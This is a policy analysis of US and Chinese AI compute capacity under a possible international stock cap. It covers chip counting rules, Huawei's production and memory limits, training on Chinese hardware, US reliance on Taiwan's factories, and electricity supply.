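The United States has more compute abroad than China but depends on it much less. The high estimate of 17 million H100e includes American companies' chips abroad, and 14 million are in the United States, which suggests that these companies owned roughly 3 million abroad at the end of 2025. That is more than the middle estimate of China's domestic stock. The figure is rough, and Epoch's ownership data don't break it down between Europe, the Gulf and Asia.

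Investment figures suggest that compute is growing in Southeast Asia and the Gulf. American cloud companies are putting more than $21 billion into AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, describes a 2025 agreement with the United Arab Emirates that included a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If those were all B200s, they would amount to about 1.25 million H100e a year. These were plans, not deliveries, and American companies would not necessarily own all the chips.

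A host government could cut the power to an American data centre, seize it, or forbid its owner to move work for a breakout there. Losing all 3 million H100e abroad would still leave the United States with more than four-fifths of its companies' compute. China would gain only if a host seized the chips, got them running and gave China access. Egan notes that even close allies have called for alternatives to American compute, which suggests some hosts will want more control over the machines on their territory.

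### Counting by location, owner or user

A stock cap needs a rule for assigning each chip to a country. With the middle estimates for China and the 17 million for American companies, the totals at the end of 2025 would be roughly as follows.

| Counting rule | United States (million H100e) | China (million H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the chip | 14 | 1.9 | 7 to 1 |
| Nationality of the owner | 17 | 1.9, plus any chips owned abroad | up to 9 to 1 |
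| Nationality of the user | 16 or less | 2.9 | 5.5 to 1 or less |

Counting compute by user moves a million H100e from the United States to China, on the assumption that American companies own all the compute that Chinese companies rent. Subtracting the chips that other foreign customers use would lower the American total further.

Which country benefits from a counting rule depends on the design of the cap. Under an equal stock cap, each country wants its own total to be low. Counting by owner favors China, because its companies can rent a million H100e that count toward the American total. Counting by user favors the United States, because the same chips count toward China's total. With a ceiling of 3 million H100e, China would then already be almost at the limit, although it could lose a third of its total in a day. Counting by location leaves out the compute both countries have abroad,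 but it favors the United States because American companies have more compute abroad and would keep control of it in a crisis.

Under a proportional freeze, these preferences partly reverse, because a larger starting total becomes a larger permanent allowance. China would gain from counting by user if it could later replace its rented chips with its own. Otherwise, part of its allowance would consist of chips that the United States could switch off.

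User counts are also the hardest to make. The November rule already requires chip sellers to obtain a data centre's checks on its customers, including their indirect owners. It covers computing power used to train or supply models for Chinese entities, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A cap based on users would need rules for the same cases, such as a Singaporean company that trains a model for a Chinese client.

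Where chips are located is the best guide to a country's breakout capacity, because a government can take over the chips on its own soil no matter who owns or rents them. But a cap that counted only chips inside the two countries would encourage both to build data centers in Malaysia and the Gulf, so it would also need to limit the chips their companies own or rent in third countries.

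## China's domestic chip production

In a breakout, domestic factories would be China's only source of new AI chips that foreign governments could not cut off overnight, but their output is still small. In a September 2026 model, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, which designs most of China's accelerators, will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia, whose chips come from factories in Taiwan, will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. About 40 percent of the computing power of Huawei's 2026 chips depends on foreign memory, mostly from a stockpile that Epoch expects to run out that year.

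### From wafer to cluster

Production starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory prints many copies of a circuit, called dies. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes the logic dies in Huawei's newest chips, which do the arithmetic. Export controls prevent SMIC from buying extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so it uses older deep-ultraviolet machines, whose light has a longer wavelength and can't draw the finest lines in one pass. SMIC has to build up the pattern in several passes, which slows production and creates more opportunities for misalignment.

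SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects the gap to stay near twofold through 2030, because TSMC will keep improving and China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines until later.

The older machines also reduce yield, the share of dies that work. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that SMIC's yields are below 50 percent, compared with 90 percent at TSMC for the same class of chip. Yields are lowest for large dies, because a single defect can ruin a die and a larger die is more likely to contain one. In an illustration from Epoch AI, a process that yields 70 percent for a 137 mm² phone chip would yield only 12 percent for an 800 mm² die.

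The same defect rate implies yields of about 18 percent for the 665-square-millimetre logic dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip of 2025, and 35 percent for the 400-square-millimetre logic dies in its successor, the 950. Each chip has two of these dies. The smaller dies would give Huawei about twice as much working silicon from each wafer, but the 950 has half the rated speed of an H100, compared with about three-quarters for the 910C. McGuire suggests in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that this drop in speed may mean SMIC made few or none of the 910C's dies. A teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC, which had made them for Huawei's shell companies in violation of export controls.

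SMIC's capacity is probably not the bottleneck. At a 35 percent yield, a wafer would provide about 50 good dies, so a million 950s would take about 3,300 wafers a month. That is only about 6 percent of the 60,000 advanced wafers a month that Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, forecast SMIC would be able to process in 2026.

In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) nonetheless consider this capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. SMIC used 97.3 percent of its total capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. The two views are compatible if most advanced wafers go to phone processors, which are smaller and more profitable to make. In that case, smaller AI chip designers may struggle to get capacity even though Huawei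 has enough.

The next step is packaging, in which a factory mounts the logic dies and memory on an interposer, a layer of silicon with dense wiring. Packaging is a relative strength for China, which has large and experienced packaging companies. It will get harder, though, because Huawei plans to quadruple performance per chip from the 950 to the 970, planned for 2028, while SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20 percent. Most of the gain must come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and one bad component can ruin a package with many good ones.

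Huawei then links the finished chips into large systems using optical modules, which convert electrical signals to light and are also scarce. Developers also need software to divide the work among the chips. Huawei's software, CANN, is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so a larger share of each chip's rated speed goes unused.

### Why memory is the tightest constraint

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of ordinary memory dies joined by vertical connections. To make it, the manufacturer thins the dies, cuts thousands of tiny holes in them, fills the holes with metal and aligns the stack. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron dominate the market, and the United States prohibits all three from supplying HBM to Chinese customers, according to unwire.hk's *華為將發表客製化 HBM 論文 數據接腳是 HBM4 標準兩倍* (2026).

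China's largest memory maker, CXMT, produces plenty of ordinary memory but little HBM. According to Patel and colleagues, it had a total capacity of more than 250,000 wafers a month in 2025 and used only 5,000 of them for HBM at the end of that year. Epoch AI uses a forecast in which CXMT's HBM capacity rises to 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

Chinese companies used foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to make up for a shortage of domestic supply. They had bought about 13 million stacks by the time American export controls took full effect at the end of 2024. Samsung alone shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement. The stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips.

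Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would be unable to make a million chips in 2026. They expected Chinese HBM to be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, which is close to Epoch's later estimate of 240,000. But Huawei also designed the 950PR, a version of the 950 that probably uses slower memory, similar to that in phones. The 950PR is meant for processing users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data. It has less than half the memory bandwidth of the 950DT, the version with HBM, so it is a poor substitute for tasks that constantly move data in and out of memory.

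Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's 2026 production by source of memory. Multiplying the units by each chip's rated speed gives the computing power in the last column. The rows add up to slightly less than Epoch's total because of rounding.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
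| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Huawei could sustain about 500,000 H100e a year without foreign memory, and only 120,000 of these would have HBM. Even this output depends on foreign lithography machines, which SMIC still uses. Epoch bases its smuggling figures, which it calls highly speculative, on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

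The estimate for Chinese HBM may be too high. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that the supplier of Huawei's own HBM was unknown. The total of 1.5 million chips also looks ambitious. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in the first half of the year, so Huawei would have to ship more than 900,000 in the second half to reach it.

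### The forecast to 2030

Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would grow to around 1 million H100e a year by 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's. It estimated how many HBM wafers CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, would process, how much usable memory those wafers would provide, and how many Ascend chips Huawei could make with its share. It assumed Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65 percent in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers take more.

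Epoch also assumed that CXMT reaches each year's capacity figure only at the end of that year and that a finished chip takes five months from the start of wafer production. These two assumptions reduce the 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four. Their effect is smaller in later years, but it shows how much the forecast depends on when CXMT expands.

In 2026 Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and its chips get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Nvidia's output of computing power is therefore nearly 200 times what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11-fold, but the difference in computing power per gigabyte grows to ninefold, so the overall gap is still about 100-fold. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's 2028 output would be 3.2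 percent of Nvidia's, compared with about 1 percent when measured by computing power.

Smuggling more HBM would increase Huawei's output, but only to a limited extent. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, its output would reach about 11 million H100e. The memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

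In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100e. The scenario assumes that Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM, but one estimate puts China's total memory capacity at 1.4 million wafers. Using that estimate reduces the projected output to 8 to 13 million H100e.

Logic dies might also become scarce at this scale. The scenario assumes a chip with eight times the 4-bit computing speed of the 950. If transistor density rises by only a fifth and Huawei finds no other way to speed up its circuits, each chip will need almost seven times as much silicon. At the 35 percent yield calculated above, 12 to 18 million H100e would take roughly 65,000 to 100,000 advanced wafers a month. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's total capacity will be 80,000 wafers a month in 2027. Better yields or new factories could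 solve the problem, but a larger supply of memory alone would not be enough.

### The case for faster progress

Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. In 2025 the US Commerce Department estimated that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire's deliberately aggressive scenario was 800,000 Huawei chips, which is now Epoch's central estimate. The same scenario has Huawei making 4 million chips in 2027, but McGuire calculates that Huawei's total computing power would still be only about 2 percent of Nvidia's that year because Nvidia's chips are improving so quickly.

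Huawei expects to have the Ascend 960DT ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, with roughly double the performance of the 950, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026). The 970 and 980 are due in 2028 and 2029, each doubling performance again. If Huawei meets this schedule, its chips will improve sooner than McGuire expected. But as long as memory is scarce, faster chips will raise total computing power only if they deliver more of it per gigabyte of memory.

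Huawei has acknowledged the shortage. *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」？* (田) reports that senior Huawei executive Xu Zhijun said AI chips, optical modules and memory are all in very short supply. His statement is good evidence because a company trying to win customers from Nvidia has little reason to exaggerate its difficulties. The same article cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Chinese companies will have 86 percent of China's AI chip market by 2030, but they could reach that share with low production if few foreign chips are available.

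Huawei's strongest argument is its linked systems, which it calls supernodes. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 chips so that they can work as one machine, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 supernodes using the 910C are already in use. If each has 384 chips, together they contain at least 384,000 chips, or about 290,000 H100e. The newer Atlas 950 is designed to connect 8,192 chips. The Indian Express' *China’s Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* reports that Huawei's largest clusters can support up to a million processors, but this does not mean that Huawei has built one that large.

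In Huawei's simulations, a 100,000-chip cluster built from large supernodes has 2.75 times the utilization of one built from ordinary eight-chip servers. Huawei also says communication takes up more than 40 percent of training time in the ordinary cluster. If the share were 40 percent, eliminating communication would improve utilization only 1.7-fold, so the claimed gain requires either a much larger share or other improvements that Huawei hasn't described.

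Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei is most competitive, but doubts that they can make up for weaker chips. Data traveling between distant chips in the Atlas 950 has to pass through shared connections, which may become congested. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to tell whether this happens. Huawei may also be scaling back its plans. The system planned for the Ascend 960 was to connect 15,488 chips, but the one announced in September 2026 connects 4,096, according to dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026).

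A breakthrough in manufacturing would change the forecast more. One possibility is LogicFolding, Huawei's method of stacking two layers of logic to fit more transistors into the same area. Global Times' *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* reports Huawei's claim that it has mass-produced a phone chip this way, with a 53.5 percent increase in density. AI chips are much harder to stack because they are larger and hotter. If 12 percent of large dies work, only about 1 percent of random pairs will have two working dies. Huawei doesn't plan to use the method in an Ascend chip until 2030.

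A Huawei-backed company has built a prototype of an advanced deep-ultraviolet lithography machine, but analysts think it is years away from production at ASML's standard, according to 田. Even a successful machine would mainly protect China against losing access to foreign deep-ultraviolet equipment, and it would not replace extreme-ultraviolet lithography.

Progress in memory could come sooner. CXMT has reportedly begun trial production of HBM3E, a generation close to the current frontier, and might mass-produce it in 2027, according to *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* in Tom's Hardware. Huawei will present its own HBM design, with twice as many data connections as the current standard, in February 2027. It has not announced a production date or yield, according to unwire.hk, so the design is weak evidence about supply in the next few years.

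Other Chinese companies add to Huawei's production. The largest, Cambricon, shipped an estimated 142,000 accelerators in 2025, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026). But these companies draw on the same supply of Chinese HBM as Huawei. If they used their share as efficiently as Huawei does, China's total output with domestic HBM in 2028 would be about 1.5 million H100e instead of 1 million. Their chips also use different software and networks, so a developer could not easily combine them with Ascends in a single training run. In a breakout, they would be more useful for experiments and for running existing models.

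China had about 3 million H100e in mid-2026. Even if domestic production in 2028 is three times Epoch's estimate, it would take a year to add another 3 million. That would be a large gain, but it would do little to close the gap with the United States in a breakout lasting a few months.

### Training frontier models on Chinese chips

More than 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western chips, according to Blablová and Rahman. The first Chinese model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware appeared in January 2024. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, later tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. It couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and returned to Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI.

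The record since then is better but harder to interpret. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026 and said it had optimized the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used them in some of the training. According to a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder said the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham concludes that these could serve DeepSeek's customers and handle much of its post-training. Much of post-training consists of running many independent copies of a model, which makes it easier to divide among weak chips than pre-training. There is no confirmation that DeepSeek used Huawei chips to pre-train V4.

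The best evidence comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company, which says it trained LongCat 2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. The model uses about 48 billion parameters for each token, or piece of text, and was trained on 35 trillion tokens. By the standard rule of six operations per active parameter per token, the training took about 10²⁵ FLOP.

Cunningham tested whether the claim was plausible. Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800. That description fits Huawei's older 910B but not the 910C. At 30 percent utilization and with a realistic allowance for failures, 50,000 such chips would need about 33 days for the run. The claim is consistent with what Meituan has disclosed about its hardware and network, but nobody outside the company has verified it. Meituan hasn't published the actual utilization, the failure rate or how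 long the run took. LongCat performs below the leading models.

LongCat matters more for a cap on training runs than its benchmark scores suggest. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement sets the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the compute used to train LongCat. If Meituan's account is accurate, a Chinese company could exceed that cap in three or four days of training on domestic chips.

Pre-training a model the size of Kimi K3, one of the strongest Chinese models, takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Cunningham estimates that this larger breakout run would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, with a range of 33 to 146 days. The same number of Nvidia GB300s could do it in about five days. A GB300's rated speed is about five times that of a 950DT, but its actual training speed is eight to ten times as high.

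These estimates imply that the Ascend chips achieve about 11 percent of their rated 8-bit speed after all delays, and the GB300s about 22 percent. At 11 percent, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP at Huawei's Horinger data centre would take about 21 months, rather than the 144 days calculated earlier on the assumption of 50 percent. For Colossus 2, the largest American site, the time would increase from ten days to about three weeks. Chinese developers could improve their utilization with experience, and export controls give them a strong reason to try. For now, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which develops Kimi, appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

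### Production as a reserve under a cap

A cap on finished chips would leave China's chip factories in place. SMIC has almost no idle lines today, but it could begin a breakout by switching lines from phone processors to Ascend dies, since the same lines make both. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. Under a cap that stopped accelerator production but allowed phone processors, SMIC could also keep improving its yields.

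HBM production would be harder to maintain because HBM has few uses outside AI accelerators. CXMT could move its workers and wafers to ordinary memory during a cap. To move them back, it would need working equipment for making and stacking the dies, and engineers who still knew how to get good yields from it. A large memory industry would therefore not give China an equally large reserve of HBM capacity.

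China could also store parts, as it did when it bought 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the 2024 controls. With enough logic dies and the 80 percent packaging yield that Epoch assumes, those stacks would be enough for about 1.3 million 910Cs, or 1 million H100e, which is more than half of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025. A cap that covered only finished chips would not count stored parts, and announcing a cap months in advance would encourage both countries to store more of them.

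Epoch AI's figure of five months from wafer start to finished chip is the best available guide to how fast production could respond. The figure is for lines that are already running, so a factory that has to restart would take at least that long. If China stopped making accelerators under a cap and then resumed at a rate of 1 million H100e a year, the first chips would appear after five months, and China would have produced about 580,000 H100e by the end of the first year.

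With stored parts, China could skip the wafer stage and have the first chips ready much sooner, but packaging would limit the pace. At Huawei's estimated rate for 2026, about 125,000 chips a month, packaging 1.3 million chips would take around ten months. China could shorten this by building spare packaging lines during the cap or, if the agreement didn't count finished packages as chips, by storing them without installing them.

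This reserve matters more under a lower cap. If China were allowed 3 million H100e, the 580,000 from a restarted industry would increase its stock by less than a fifth in the first year. With a cap of 300,000, the same production would nearly triple it.

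## United States dependence on factories in Taiwan

American companies design most of the world's AI accelerators, but factories in Taiwan make them, using memory from South Korea. If the United States lost access to Taiwan, the roughly 22 million H100e it had in mid-2026 would keep working, but its stock would almost stop growing until at least 2028, when the first American plant able to finish such chips is due to start production. Losing access would barely slow a breakout that started from a large stock and took a few weeks. If both countries were held to the same low cap on their stocks, however, the United States could lose its lead.

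### From design to server

Nvidia designs its accelerators in California and owns no chip factories. American statistics miss much of the value such companies create and so understate GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points, according to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026). But a chip design is useful in a breakout only if a factory can turn it into hardware.

Making Nvidia's B200 involves many countries. TSMC makes two large compute dies for each chip in Taiwan or Arizona, using lithography machines from the Netherlands and other tools and chemicals from Japan and the United States. Memory makers, mainly in South Korea, supply eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Micron is American, but its HBM has so far come from plants in Asia. TSMC then mounts the dies and memory on an interposer using chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS) packaging. In late 2025 all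 its CoWoS plants were in Taiwan, according to I-Connect007, so a B200 die made in Arizona had to cross the Pacific twice to reach an American data centre.

Contract manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese, build the accelerators into servers in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States, and data centre owners then install the servers. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 suppliers and partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

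Estimates of Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips range from 62 percent, in a Bloomberg Economics analysis published by Insurance Journal (2026), to more than 90 percent, in The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. The estimates probably differ because they count different chips as most advanced. The exact share matters little for a breakout because nearly all leading accelerators are packaged in Taiwan.

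### What the Arizona plants can make

TSMC's first plant in Phoenix uses the 4-nanometre process that the B200 and Nvidia's other Blackwell chips need. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the plant is increasing production and already contributes to profits. A TSMC executive said its yields were close to those in Taiwan, according to *TSMC “美애리조나에 패키징 공장…2029년 이전 구축* (정).

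TSMC planned to start moving equipment into a second American plant in late 2026 and to begin production there in 2027. Nvidia's Rubin chips, the successors to Blackwell, need a 3-nanometre process that the first plant doesn't have, so making them in the United States has to wait for the second. A third plant is due to receive equipment from September 2027. According to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs*, TSMC has also promised at least four more plants, which would bring its planned American investment to $265 billion, but it has given no timeline for building them.

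TSMC doesn't publish the share of Arizona's output that goes into AI accelerators. An early batch of 20,000 wafers included Blackwell dies as well as chips for AMD and Apple, according to Wccftech's *TSMC's Arizona Plant Successfully Ships First Batch*. The AI share could grow large in a breakout. When TSMC announced the first plant in 2020, it planned a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. A wafer holds about 60 B200-sized dies. If 70 percent of them work, each wafer provides 42 dies, enough for 21 B200s at two dies each. The plant could then supply dies for 420,000 B200s a month, or about 1 million H100e. One month at that rate would exceed Huawei's estimated output for all of 2026, but TSMC would have to turn away all the plant's other customers to reach it.

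Packaging and memory are the tighter limits. TSMC aims to have CoWoS packaging in Arizona before 2029. Amkor, an American packaging company, expects to finish its Arizona plant by mid-2027 and start production in early 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠*. *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* (Chen, 2026) reports that the two companies signed a ten-year agreement in June 2026 to expand advanced packaging in the state. New packaging plants also take time to reach full output, so the United States could get few new top-end chips without Taiwan in a breakout before 2028.

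Two stopgaps might help. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico, and Nvidia has agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel and work with it on AI chips, according to Jacobs in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*. But Intel's methods differ from CoWoS, so Nvidia would have to redesign and test the package. Nvidia also sells some chips that don't need CoWoS, such as the RTX Pro 6000, but these use graphics memory instead of HBM and would be more useful for running models than for training them. Samsung's new plants in Texas don't change the estimate much, because they would add logic dies, which are not the bottleneck.

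To package 420,000 B200s a month, the Arizona plant would need about 3.4 million HBM stacks a month. In four months, it would need as many stacks as China bought in total before the 2024 export controls. In 2024, SK hynix announced a plant in Indiana to stack and package HBM, with production planned for 2028. The memory dies would still come from South Korea, so the United States would depend on South Korea even if it packaged its own AI chips.

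American plants also depend on China. Companies based in China provide about 1 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy, but factories in China produce about 5 percent, according to Xataka's *EEUU depende de China para fabricar chips más de lo que reconoce*. China also processes 90 percent of the world's rare earths, some of which chipmakers need. Beijing could stop these exports on the first day of an American breakout. The plants could probably run for a while on stockpiled materials, so the threat is greater in a breakout that lasts a year or more.

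### Losing the flow but keeping the stock

In the breakout formula, losing supply from Taiwan's factories would reduce g, the number of H100e that arrive each day, and leave the existing stock N unchanged. The American stock grew by about 8 million H100e in the first half of 2026, so g was about 44,000 a day.

New chips from Taiwan would matter to a breakout only if the computation were so large that the existing stock needed many months to finish it. Suppose an American project takes half of the mid-2026 stock, or 11 million H100e, and achieves 22 percent of the chips' rated 8-bit speed. A breakout that requires 10²⁸ FLOP would take 24 days of computing without new chips, and 23 days if Taiwan kept supplying chips and the project got all of them. For 10²⁹ FLOP, the computing time would be about 240 days without new chips and 180 with them. These figures optimistically assume that the work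 divides perfectly among millions of chips, but the pattern doesn't depend on that assumption.

A cut-off would also take time to have an effect. If accelerators take three months to install, about 4 million of the 22 million H100e were not yet in service in mid-2026, and American data centres could keep growing for about three months after the last delivery. After a few years without deliveries, the stock would shrink because accelerators wear out.

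### Taiwan as supplier, neutral or under blockade

Access to Taiwan's factories matters much more under a low equal stock cap. Suppose each country may hold 300,000 H100e and has destroyed its surplus. Neither has made accelerators during the cap, and both break out on the same day. Restarted production lines deliver their first chips after five months. The United States then receives 44,000 H100e a day if Taiwan supplies it. China makes 500,000 H100e a year, or about 1,400 a day, which is roughly what Huawei could sustain in 2026 without foreign memory.

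| Taiwan's position | United States after one year (H100e) | China after one year (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies the United States | 9.7 million | 590,000 |
| Neutral | 300,000, plus any chips packaged at home | 590,000 |
| Under blockade | 300,000, plus any chips packaged at home | 590,000 or less |

If Taiwan supplies the United States, the first week of deliveries more than doubles the American stock. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* treats this as the natural case, because TSMC depends on equipment from the United States and its allies and so falls within the American sphere of influence. This dependence would make it hard for TSMC to refuse American orders for long. It would give the United States less leverage in the first weeks, because TSMC's existing machines would keep running without new deliveries from abroad.

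Taiwan could instead stay neutral and refuse to make accelerators for either country while the cap was in dispute. It would have a strong reason to do so if China threatened to attack any supplier of an American breakout. Neutrality would hurt the United States far more than China, since export controls already keep Chinese companies from buying TSMC's most advanced AI chips. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign chip factories.

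China would then have about twice the American stock after a year, but this overstates its advantage because about three-quarters of its added computing power would come from chips with slower memory, which are poorly suited to training. Counting only the new chips with HBM, China would have about 370,000 H100e. The United States could also still use the Arizona plant, which is subject to American law, and might have some packaging of its own by 2028. Even so, the case for an American lead would be much weaker than today's seven-to-one ratio of stocks suggests.

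In a blockade, the Chinese navy would stop Taiwan's exports whatever Taiwan's government wanted. The United States would lose the same accelerators as in the neutral case. It would also lose servers, networking equipment and ordinary chips from Taiwan, which would slow the installation of accelerators it already had.

A blockade of Taiwan would also stop growth in the number of chips China rents abroad or smuggles in, because most of them are Nvidia chips that TSMC made. China would have one reserve, a large number of Nvidia H200s that are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing has in effect blocked their import to help Chinese chipmakers, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

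A blockade of Taiwan would do little to slow an American breakout that needed only 24 days of computing on existing chips. It would work better against a breakout from a low cap, where the American advantage depends on future production. A low cap might give China more reason to blockade Taiwan in a crisis, because each month of Taiwanese production would add far more to American breakout capacity than to China's.

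Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that the chip supply chain deters China from attacking. No country can bring the whole chain within its borders, and TSMC's factories can't run without Dutch machines and the rest of the supply network, so China couldn't take over Taiwan's chip industry by conquering the island. This is a good argument against invading to capture the factories, but a weaker one against a blockade meant to deny chips to the United States, because such a blockade would succeed even if the factories stopped.

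American intelligence agencies judge that China's leaders don't currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification, according to The Straits Times. The agencies made that assessment with no cap in place, and an American breakout from one might change Beijing's plans.

### Why economic exposure is a different measure

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the American economy. Its researcher Daniel Carey used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. An analyst can use them to trace a chip into a circuit board, then into a car or a phone, and estimate how much production would stop without it. Carey modelled a Taiwan shock and a broader decoupling of supply chains.

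China is so exposed partly because it assembles a large share of the world's electronics from imported parts. AI and other technology goods made up 33 percent of its exports by August 2026, and technology products made up 37 percent of its imports over roughly the preceding 14 months, according to *AI bust hurts Chinese stocks far more than GDP* (2026).

Other studies also find that China would lose more than the United States, but by smaller margins. A confidential 2022 study for the American chip industry projected that losing Taiwan's chips would cut output by 11 percent in the United States and 16 percent in China, according to Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026). Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would reduce first-year GDP by 6.6 percent in the United States and 11 percent in China. China's loss is about 1.5 times the American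 loss in the first study and 1.7 times in the second. These ratios aren't directly comparable with Epoch's, because a war would disrupt much more than the supply of chips.

None of these figures measures breakout capacity. A shortage of cheap controller chips can shut a car factory and reduce GDP without delaying a training run. In the Bloomberg war scenario, South Korea loses 23 percent of its GDP, about twice China's loss, but that percentage doesn't indicate how quickly South Korea could train a frontier model. Ranking countries by how much of their supply of new accelerators they would lose gives nearly the reverse of Epoch's order. China would lose much less in a break with Taiwan because export controls have already forced it to build its own production, while the United States gets nearly all its new accelerators from Taiwan.

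Economic exposure matters more for what China would be willing to do. A blockade would put a far larger part of China's economy at risk than its AI industry alone, so Beijing might hold back even when it would gain from stopping chip deliveries to the United States.

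## Electric power and data-centre construction

If a breakout uses chips that are already installed, China's abundant electricity does little to offset its shortage of chips, because the installed chips already have power. Electricity matters when a country has more new or stored chips than its powered buildings can hold. The United States is closer to that position than China.

### What China's electricity advantage amounts to

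*6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) quotes Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, as saying that the United States is less competitive in energy than in any other key input to AI. Official statistics support him. In 2024, China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity and the United States about 4,400. China added more than 400 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity that year, and the United States added about 50. The gap in usable power is smaller than the gap in capacity because most of China's additions were wind and solar plants, which on average run well below full output.

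American grids are also slow to connect new plants and customers. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, American power plants that opened in 2023 had typically requested a grid connection about five years earlier.

But AI chips use a small share of either country's electricity. China's roughly 3 million H100e would need about 6 GW at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, or 8 to 9 GW with cooling. China's power stations produce more than 1,100 GW on average. Ostrovsky also notes that a lack of chips is the constraint on Chinese AI for now, but electricity could become critical if the supply of chips grew.

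### Power per H100e

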